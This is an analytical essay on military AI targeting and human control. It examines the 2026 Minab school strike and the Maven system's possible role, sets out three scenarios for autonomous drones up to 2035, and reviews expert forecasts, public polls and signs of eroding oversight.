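The Navy blamed the captain of the USS *Stark* for failing to defend his ship and removed him from command. The Pentagon revised its rules of engagement to make clearer that captains could act against an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to attack. Less than fourteen months later, the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in the same region. The new rules were only part of the reason, since the crew had also misread its data, but officers in the Gulf knew that the *Stark*'s captain had lost his command after waiting.

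| Crisis | Did people agree on the cause? | Was a remedy ready? | Who could act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes, on slow communication | Yes | Two frightened leaders | Hotline and partial test ban |
| Able Archer, 1983 | No, and the public did not know | No | Reagan, but only for one side | Perhaps a change of attitude |
| *Stark*, 1987 | Yes, the crew waited too long | Yes | The Pentagon | Crews readier to fire |
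| Stock market, 2010 | Only partly | Yes | One regulator | Trading halts within five weeks |

The *Stark* disaster met all three conditions, and it led to less caution. The theory predicts when a disaster will change policy but not in which direction. The obvious remedy is more human control if people died because a machine fired wrongly, and more automation if they died because a person reacted too slowly.

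### The school in Minab

The current test is the US-Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That morning, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. Air Force Times reported that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had its own website.

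The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156, of whom 120 were pupils. These two counts are close and include details of who died, so they are probably more reliable than the early totals of 175 or more.

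The most detailed official findings published so far come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found that US forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there without adequately verifying it. It considered this reckless and therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In a legal analysis, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

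### What the AI systems did

According to senior US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. The day before the war, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude, which was part of Maven. Earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* said the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that Maven can condense hours or days of planning into minutes. Airwars found that the attackers hit more sites in the opening days than in the first days of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including Gaza.

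None of this shows that software proposed the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified it as one, but no public answer has settled the question. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites *New York Times* reporting that the military did not necessarily use the Claude-powered part of Maven for this strike.

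### Old data, human failure or AI?

The best-supported explanation is that the targeting data was out of date. The *New York Times* reported in March that, according to a preliminary US inquiry, Central Command (the headquarters running the war) relied on coordinates supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose outdated records treated the school building as belonging to the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report whose sources also thought an intelligence error was probably the cause.

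People had several chances to catch the error. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the finding did not reach the staff who prepared targets. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development platform also had alerts for out-of-date information about potential targets. Most seriously, senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" at the start of the war, sources told CNN (Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

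The Pentagon also had fewer people working to prevent such mistakes. After earlier strikes killed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, a 2019 law directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration set up teams to help commanders do it. Hegseth cut those teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026). A former branch chief in the Pentagon's civilian protection office said the cuts stopped its work on updating the "no-strike" lists of protected sites. In another former official's opinion, the bombing was a natural result of such changes. The old record had been in place for years before the cuts, but a better list might have stopped the strike.

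The evidence that AI contributed is weaker. Semafor's sources blamed humans, but in October Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators, in unpublished findings, blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI. Crust News, which is hostile to the administration, relayed the report. Both accounts could be right. If an officer assumed that Maven had checked its sources, that would be a human error that would not have happened without the software.

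AI could also have contributed just by letting staff prepare strikes faster. If 1% of the sites in a target database have since become civilian, staff who prepare 100 strikes for the first day will include about one such site, and staff who prepare 1,000 will include about ten, even if the software copies every record perfectly. The same analysts would also have less time to check each site. But a Guard base near the Strait of Hormuz was an obvious target, and planners working by hand from the same database might have included the school too. Old data and human failures therefore seem to have caused the strike, and AI may have made those failures harder to catch.

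### Inquiries and changes by December 2026

The US military had evidence of its responsibility within a week. Its investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April, and in May the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised to publish the findings when the work was done. But by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One of CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation. A US official disputed this, saying the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and the delay reflected failures going back years.

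Members of Congress from both parties asked for the findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a renewed demand on 13 July. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also said Congress had not received enough information. In September Representative Thomas Massie, another Republican, filed an impeachment resolution against Hegseth that mentions the school, and witnesses testified to Congress about AI targeting. In October, according to Bloomberg, Hegseth's advisers told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had apparently not published it by early December. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

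According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg, Central Command now reviews planned targets more strictly before a strike and uses more public information about civilian activity. Together with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it made dozens of changes to the software, which can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian.

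These changes could save lives. Public information would have shown that the building was a school, and software is well suited to comparing old and new satellite images of thousands of sites. But the platform already had alerts before the strike, and commanders bypassed them, so more alerts will help only if commanders must resolve them before approving a target. Maven also cannot correct the databases it draws on. Because the changes are internal procedures, Central Command can drop them as easily as it adopted them.

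No binding limit on AI targeting is known to have followed the strike. Such a limit may be more likely since Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterms (CBS News, *Trump asking advisers if Hegseth should stay after midterm losses, sources say*). From January they can call hearings and subpoena documents. They want more oversight of the Pentagon, and Hegseth has responded defiantly (Brest, 2026, *Hegseth after GOP midterm losses*). However, the president can veto a new law, and the treaty proposals discussed in Geneva would not have applied to this strike, because people approved it.

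### Why nobody has to accept the blame

When people and software share a decision that ends in disaster, each person involved can argue that another person or the software could have prevented it, and in Minab all of these arguments might be correct.

| Possible cause | What its critics could say | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Old database record | The intelligence agency should have updated it | Set an expiry date for target records |
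| Analyst's finding that went nowhere | Staff should have shared it | Connect the databases |
| Bypassed alerts | Commanders should have heeded them | Block approval until someone resolves the alert |
| Cuts to civilian protection | Hegseth should have kept the staff | Restore the teams |
| Speed and trust in software | The Pentagon should have slowed the process down | Limit the number of targets per reviewer |

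Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes. This makes the commanders responsible and shields the software from blame. A commander can reply that the system showed the site as a military target. The supplier can say that its product displayed the data it received, and those who maintained the data can say that the platform displayed a warning not to trust it.

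This argument continues because details of the strike remain secret. Outsiders do not know who approved it, how long the review took, whether an alert appeared on the approver's screen, or where the target ranked on a software-generated list. Records of these details would probably show which failures mattered most. Without them, President Trump could blame Iran in March, say in June that "mistakes are made", and say in July that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report". The uncertainty helps a government that opposes limits, because it can answer each proposal by pointing to a different cause.

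The 2010 crash suggests that reformers can get around the problem by choosing remedies that work for several of the possible causes. A rule requiring a recent image and a second source before any target is approved would have helped in Minab whether the main fault lay with the database, the commanders or the software. A commander might resist the rule because it would slow down the first day of a war.

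### What kind of disaster might lead to binding limits?

A disaster is more likely to lead to limits if investigators can show that no human approved the attack, if it harms or frightens powerful states, and if the remedy requires those states to give up little. The Minab strike did not clearly meet any of these conditions. People approved it, the victims were citizens of an enemy country, and the remedy, slower targeting, would have reduced the number of early attacks.

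An autonomous air defence system that shot down an airliner full of passengers from several major powers would come closer. Wreckage, radar data and radio recordings from outside the responsible army could establish much of what happened. States could ban automatic fire near civilian air routes without giving up much else. There is a precedent. Eight months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing all 269 people on board, the members of the UN's civil aviation agency agreed to a treaty amendment against using weapons on civilian aircraft in flight. But the amendment came into force only in 1998, ten years after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655.

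A brief clash between the automated ships or drones of two nuclear powers might also lead to reform, if it frightened both leaders as much as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. They could agree on a hotline for AI incidents or a minimum distance between their machines. Such an agreement would probably cover only the situation that had frightened them, and might do nothing about targeting software. The military that lost the clash could also decide that its weapons had been too slow.

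### Why waiting for a disaster is a poor plan

A calculation with invented figures shows how unreliable disasters are as a route to reform. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a serious disaster involving military AI. Suppose also that the cause becomes clear in half of such cases, a suitable proposal is ready in 60%, and the governments concerned are willing to act in 40%. If these conditions are independent, the chance of reform in any year is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 2.4%. Over ten years, the chance of reform is about 22%, while the expected number of disasters is two. A disaster might make governments more willing to act, but a plan that depends on meeting all these conditions after people have died will often fail.

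Delay also makes reform harder. An army that has cut its targeting staff from thousands to twenty cannot easily return to slow reviews, and its officers may no longer know how to do them. A nuclear disaster might convince everyone that reform is needed but leave little to reform. Reforms that follow a crisis may also not last, as the fate of the Pentagon's civilian protection teams shows.

In the example above, having a proposal ready for every kind of disaster would raise the chance of reform over ten years from 22% to 34%. Clear findings about the cause would help even more. Governments could agree now to preserve targeting records after any strike that kills many civilians and to give them to investigators outside the chain of command, much as they do after plane crashes. This rule would be useful even if no treaty followed. With such records from the 28 February strike on the school,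 investigators could have checked within days whether the officer who approved it had seen a warning.

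## Three futures compared: continuity, gradual erosion and reform after a crisis

Continuity, gradual erosion and reform after a crisis all start from the situation at the end of 2026. People still choose most targets and few weapons attack without approval, but software can already propose targets faster than staff can examine them closely. An invented case shows how much the scenarios could differ by the mid-2030s.

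In 2035 an army sends eight attack drones to a road that its enemy uses to supply the front. Twelve minutes into the flight, jamming cuts the radio link. One drone's camera then picks up a tanker truck parked beside some houses, with two people standing next to it. The recognition software estimates an 88% probability that it is a military fuel truck, but it is a farmer's water tanker. Nobody at headquarters can see this, so the drones will do whatever someone decided before the launch.

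### Continuity

In this scenario, AI spreads through armed forces more slowly than their leaders want. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks to the rapid change the Pentagon is calling for. Armies first automate their defences against missiles and drones, where people react too slowly. For attacks on the ground, they pay for cables, relay aircraft and better antennas to keep pilots connected to their drones. Early trials of unsupervised drones waste ammunition, and commanders stop asking for the drones.

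In 2035 a pilot still picks each target and a commander approves the strike, under national rules and existing humanitarian law. When the eight drones lose their link, they turn back unless a pilot has already locked them on to a target. No pilot has done so, and the two people survive. If the pilot had locked a drone on to the tanker before the link failed, the drone would have hit it, and the pilot and the commander would have had to explain why they took it for a military vehicle.

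Continuity takes constant effort. Suppose reviewers at a headquarters spend ten minutes on each proposed target in 2026, and the number of proposals grows by 15% a year. By 2035, the same staff would have less than three minutes for each target (10 / 1.15⁹ ≈ 2.8). To keep the ten minutes, the army would need three and a half times as many reviewers or would have to discard more than 70% of the proposals.

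### Gradual erosion

Erosion could happen in five steps, none of which requires a government to renounce human control:

1. Target proposals increase faster than staff, and review time falls a little each year.
2. Headquarters adopt AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps instead of answering a single question. Officers now approve whole plans.
3. Jamming gets worse, so the army gives its drones a mode that lets them choose targets if they lose their link. Officials allow it under a waiver for urgent need, renew the waiver twice and then make the mode standard.
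4. New officers learn the job with the software and rarely see anyone assess a target without it.
5. A rival does the same, and each army cites the other as a reason not to go back.

The second step may have begun. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for AI-assisted planning and automated workflows, and warns that military agents might need people only for a final approval. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) adds that agents in battlefield management software can behave in ways nobody programmed, which could make intelligence unreliable or targeting inaccurate.

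In the gradual erosion scenario, by 2035 a commander approves the area, the time and the types of target, and software selects the individual targets and directs the attacks. In one example, drones attack a fuel tanker because the software estimates an 88% probability that it is a military target, which is above the 85% threshold, and because the two expected civilian deaths are within the limit for a fuel truck. Staff set the threshold two years earlier for a different front.

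If the software's probabilities are accurate, 12 of every 100 trucks that it rates at 88% are misidentified. An army that attacks 500 of them in a year accepts about 60 mistaken attacks without knowing which they will be. The commander is formally accountable but, as after the Minab strike, everyone involved has an excuse: the drones operated as she ordered, the threshold was reasonable for the other front, and the software's stated uncertainty was correct.

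A prosecutor might do better to examine the choice of target category. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) argues that the use of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia likely involved a war crime, even though the civilians who died were not the target, because the drones treated all fuel canisters as targets. The hypothetical commander's order is easier to defend, since military fuel trucks are lawful targets.

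### Reform after a crisis

Until about 2030 the reform scenario looks the same as erosion. Then an automatic air defence battery shoots down an airliner carrying citizens of several major powers, and recordings from neighbouring countries show within weeks that nobody approved the shot. Diplomats already have a text from years of UN talks. Frightened governments adopt parts of it in 2032 and give their armies three years to change equipment and retrain crews.

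The outcome for the tanker depends on which weapons the new rules cover. If they cover all weapons that can kill people, the drones' warheads cannot arm without an operator's signal, so the attack fails. Outsiders can also check logs to identify the officer responsible for each strike. But if governments limit only automatic air defence, the drones attack the tanker as they would under erosion, even though diplomats can truthfully say that they have regulated autonomous weapons.

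| | Continuity | Gradual erosion | Reform after a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | A pilot | Software, within limits that staff set earlier | A pilot, because a binding rule requires it |
| What the drones do | Turn back, unless a pilot has locked on | Attack the tanker | Turn back, if the rule covers attack drones |
| Who answers for a mistake | The pilot, the commander and the state | The commander on paper, perhaps only the state in practice | A named officer and the state, with records that outsiders can check |
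| Military cost | Real fuel trucks escape when the link fails | Little at first, though staff lose the skill to check the software | Real fuel trucks escape, and armies must buy new equipment |

Human control has a military disadvantage here. If 88 of every 100 such trucks carry fuel, an army that calls off 100 attacks lets 88 loads reach the enemy. A commander who is short of soldiers will notice that loss at once, but may never hear about the water tankers.

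### What drives each scenario

In this table, + means that a driver makes a scenario more likely, − means it makes the scenario less likely, ± means it has effects in both directions, and 0 means it has little effect. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Driver | Continuity | Erosion | Reform after a crisis | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for speed | − | + | ± | Strong for air defence and jammed fronts, weak elsewhere |
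| Unreliable AI | + | − | + | Moderate, from field trials and past accidents |
| Heavy workload | − | + | 0 | Moderate: target numbers are high, but armies publish no review times |
| National doctrine | + | ± | 0 | Weak, because outsiders rarely see how armies apply it |
| Company limits | + | − | 0 | Moderate, mainly from one dispute, which suggests a small effect |
| Treaties and draft treaties | + | − | + | Moderate, from other weapons |
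| Great-power rivalry | − | + | − | Moderate, from past arms control and the UN talks |
| Public opinion | + | − | + | Strong on what people think, weak on whether it changes policy |
| Accidents | − | ± | + | Mixed: past cases led to both more and less caution |

Reliability may be the driver whose effect changes most over the decade. While AI weapons often fail, commanders have a selfish reason to keep a person involved. As the weapons improve, each attack may become safer for civilians, but commanders will lose that reason. Rules that depend on their distrust of the machines will then be harder to maintain.

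Doctrine works both ways on erosion because a strict rule slows it down, while a vague standard such as "appropriate" judgment can hide it.

A near miss in 2026 shows how accidents and rivalry can combine. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship they believed was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

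People made the decisions in this incident, and it still nearly led to a clash between two nuclear powers. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light, so human checks may have failed or may have worked just in time. The public learned of the incident only in September, and a near miss cannot create public pressure for reform while it stays secret.

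### What analysts expect

People who fear the loss of human control and people who welcome it often make the same forecast. Robin Geiss of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in warfare, including in the nuclear domain (Global Issues). He cited the pace of operations and the growing list of tasks that armies give to AI. For nuclear weapons, the evidence supports him on data analysis but not on the launch decision. Geiss considers geopolitical rivalry a serious obstacle to rules, though he thinks the major powers increasingly share the same worries. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that in July he had called for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare.

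Paul Scharre warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that combat could eventually become too fast for people to follow. Ingvild Bode's 2025 work on norms implies a slower process, in which armies come to accept a smaller human role with each new system. Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines how faster operations and reduced human control could affect arms races and deterrence. His later experiments with Lauren Kahn and others suggest that training changes how people respond to AI advice, which makes the outcome look less fixed.

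Some military writers expect machines to gain much more authority. Zweibelson (2023) predicts that people will move from in the loop to on the loop and eventually off it. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, the essay that makes this prediction, appeared in a Marine Corps University journal. Zweibelson does not expect the full change within "the next decade or two", which would put it after the mid-2030s. But Zweibelson also assumed that AI able to match people at any task was decades away, and AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that this timetable may be too slow.

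In *Beyond Belief*, an essay published by the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) favour "empowered military AI" that makes lethal decisions independently. They think critics confuse the claim that armies should not build such a system with the claim that they cannot. They also argue that moral objections have rarely stopped people from developing terrible weapons, and that states govern a military technology better once it has spread.

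The history of poison gas fits Hill and Gerras's argument fairly well, but the early ban on blinding lasers does not. Autonomous drones are more useful to an army than those lasers were, so Hill and Gerras are probably right that moral objections alone will not keep the drones off a front with heavy radio jamming. Their argument is much weaker for automated nuclear launch, which no government is known to want.

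Alex Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, made a similar prediction in *The Economist* in March 2025. He imagined a war with "AI agents at the helm" that a less advanced army would lose before it understood what was happening. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, quotes him and replies that such a future is a choice that policy, law and ethics can still shape.

The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* accepts that machines can fly and shoot better than people, but argues that deterrence still depends on the human ability to imagine what comes next. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) draws on a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 to argue for human judgment, although soldiers' exhaustion is usually given as a reason to use machines. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026) argues that the debate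 should start with whether current practice is leading to a more violent future, rather than with how to make weapons comply with the law.

Whether a human role is worth keeping depends on what the human can do in it. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* whether armies can realistically keep operators as anything more than "morally inert actioning devices". Under gradual erosion, they could not, even though every operator would still have a job.

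These forecasts have no probabilities attached, so they are hard to test. Some of the forecasters also have a stake in the answer. Wang's company sold AI services to the Pentagon, and Geiss's institute is trying to develop the kind of cooperation he recommends. Their agreement that human control is shrinking is therefore only modest evidence, weaker than the evidence from what armies already do.

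Published scenario exercises mostly test rules rather than predict events. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (Lopez Conte, 2026) contains UNIDIR scenarios about possible uses of lethal autonomous weapons and the difficulty of complying with humanitarian law. Lawyers can use such scenarios to find where a rule is unclear, for example on whether the commander in the tanker case took enough precautions, but not to estimate how often such cases will occur.

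### What the public would accept

In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch designed the survey for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) and registered their hypotheses in advance.

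Respondents rated how appropriate each use was on a scale from 1 to 7. The fully autonomous lethal system came last in every country, but only in Britain did its average, 3.89, fall below the midpoint. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on this scale it is 4.)

People who believed that AI benefits society were much more likely to support military AI. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions barely affected support for military AI overall, but it reduced support for the fully autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who consider AI powerful may not want their own country to be without it. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel. The lethal system it described was defensive, so an attack drone might well have received less support.

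American polls show similar majorities for human control. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey that Morning Consult ran for the technology think tank the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum. *National Tracking Poll* (2026) contains questions from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, asked about developing AI weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) also reports their results.

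| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 US adults, online, 25 February 2026 | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| ITIF | Same | What should the US do about AI-controlled weapons? | 21% develop and deploy, 49% research only, 13% not even research |
| ARI | 2,200 US adults, 6–8 March 2026 | Should decisions about lethal force involve meaningful human judgment? | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
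| ARI | Same | Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a life? | 29% agree, 57% disagree |
| Gallup | US adults, 2025 | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% support, 48% oppose |
| Gallup | Same | What if other nations develop them first? | 53% support |

Support for a human decision ranges from 57% to 79%, depending on the wording. The lowest figure comes from an awkwardly worded question that began "Do you believe" but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In Gallup's results, support for autonomous weapons rises 14 points when the question mentions other nations, which suggests that a government could win over many opponents by pointing to a rival's weapons. Jungherr and colleagues cite similar evidence from Horowitz and Maxey (2026) that some people object to autonomous weapons on principle, while others' objections depend on how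 well the weapons work.

Americans also tend to side with companies that set limits. In the ITIF poll, 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, and 29% would require them to give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters backed Anthropic over Hegseth. But 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about that dispute, so these opinions may change easily.

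Public opinion is a better defence against openly autonomous weapons than against the gradual erosion of human control. Under erosion, a minister could assure voters that a human makes the final decision before any use of lethal force, as 79% want, and could show them the officer's signature, even if the officer had barely reviewed the target. A poll on how many minutes an officer should spend on each target would be more useful to governments.

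### Mixed and rival futures

Current policy is closest to a combination of firm human control over nuclear launch and erosion of control elsewhere. Most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of launch, but no comparable promise covers the time officers spend on conventional targets. Conventional attacks can also affect nuclear forces. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones reportedly damaged a radar at Armavir that Russia uses to detect nuclear missiles. People chose that target, but if a future drone mistook such a radar for an ordinary air defence site, the strike could weaken a nuclear power's ability to detect missiles during a war. That country's leader would have to interpret the loss within minutes. The leader would still make the launch decision, as pledged, but in worse conditions.

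A crisis could also make armed forces automate faster. Suppose that in 2031 a swarm of drones hits a destroyer while an officer waits for confirmation, and 150 sailors die. The obvious remedy would be to let the ship's guns fire automatically at longer range, much as the attack on USS *Stark* led the Pentagon to encourage quicker firing. The navy could change that setting in days, whereas a treaty takes years. Voters also tend to care more about their own sailors than about enemy civilians. A disaster that speeds up automation is therefore at least as plausible as one that leads to binding limits.

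Reform without a crisis has some precedents, such as Kennedy's locks for American bombs in Europe and the ban on blinding lasers. Pressure for limits on military AI continues. On 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*). In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was starting this work. UNIDIR's part is a forum that will work on voluntary guidelines for companies, shared definitions of terms such as "autonomy", and the misuse of AI by armed groups. Common definitions would help because states have disagreed for years about what the terms mean, but voluntary guidelines will not stop a company that wants a contract.

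Reforms that do not slow down combat are the most likely to come early. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, recommends four: naming the people accountable for a system, auditing it with tests its makers have not seen, setting stricter conditions for riskier uses, and adopting a common NATO standard for evaluation. After considering what these would have changed in eight cases between 1988 and 2025, Chateigner concludes that each addresses a type of failure that has happened, but none is enough alone. Studying past failures helps identify missing safeguards, but it is less useful for estimating how often armies would follow them under pressure.

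The last possibility is that a state openly decides to hand over authority because machines perform better, as Hill and Gerras want. Unlike in gradual erosion, a legislature could debate what error rate to accept and decide in advance who pays for mistakes. In the tanker case, the two people would still die, but their families could receive compensation without proving that an officer was at fault. This would be more honest than relying on a signature nobody had time to consider, but people could still object that a machine should never choose to kill a person.

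Showing that a machine performs better would also take a lot of testing. If software makes no mistakes in 300 realistic trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% in those conditions (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing it to the same standard in ten kinds of terrain would take 3,000 trials, and a major update would mean repeating them all. The enemy would also look for disguises that the trials had not included. A government could meet this standard more easily for incoming missiles, which look much the same everywhere, than for trucks beside houses.

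### Signs to watch

Official promises of human control would sound much the same under continuity and erosion, so the useful signs are in budgets, records and designs.

| Sign | Points to continuity | Points to erosion | Points to reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers of senior review for autonomous weapons | Few and short | Many, and renewed without new tests | A law limits them |
| Review time per target | Stable while proposals increase | Falls from year to year | A binding minimum |
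| What drones do when they lose their link | Turn back by default | Search for a target by default | A hardware lock prevents an attack |
| Incident reports | Armies investigate but publish little | The public learns of incidents from leaks | States share or publish them under a common rule |
| Treaty votes | Large majorities, but no binding text | Fewer states sign even voluntary declarations | Major powers accept a mandate to negotiate prohibitions |
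| Contracts with AI companies | Specific limits survive | "Any lawful use" becomes standard | Legislatures set the limits |

Several of these will become clearer soon. The UN expert group must recommend a legal form for its new instrument in 2028. The Pentagon's overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 should show whether the senior review and the standard of human judgment survive. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a Pentagon memo had apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise such judgment. The current directive still contains that requirement, so the revised text will matter more than the memo.

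Several signs together can settle whether continuity or erosion is under way, even though no single sign can. Suppose someone considers the two equally likely, then learns of a sign that is three times as likely under erosion as under continuity, such as a series of renewed waivers. The probability of erosion rises from 50% to 75%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 90%. In practice the signs are often related, because the same push for speed can produce both more waivers and shorter reviews. When they are, the second sign raises the probability by less.

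Some signs are also ambiguous. A rise in incident reports may mean that more things are going wrong or that an army is reporting them more honestly. If reviewers refuse fewer targets each year, either the software has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking.

An army could plant errors to test whether reviewers are refusing fewer proposals because the software has improved or because human control has weakened. Each month, staff would secretly add 100 proposals they knew to be wrong to the reviewers' queue, and remove any that were approved before they reached a weapon. If the reviewers caught 70 in both 2027 and 2030, the lower refusal rate would probably reflect better software. If they caught 70 in 2027 but only 40 in 2030, human control would have weakened, whatever the directive required. Airport security services already test their screeners similarly, using fake weapons. The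 army could give the results to a legislative committee without revealing real targets.
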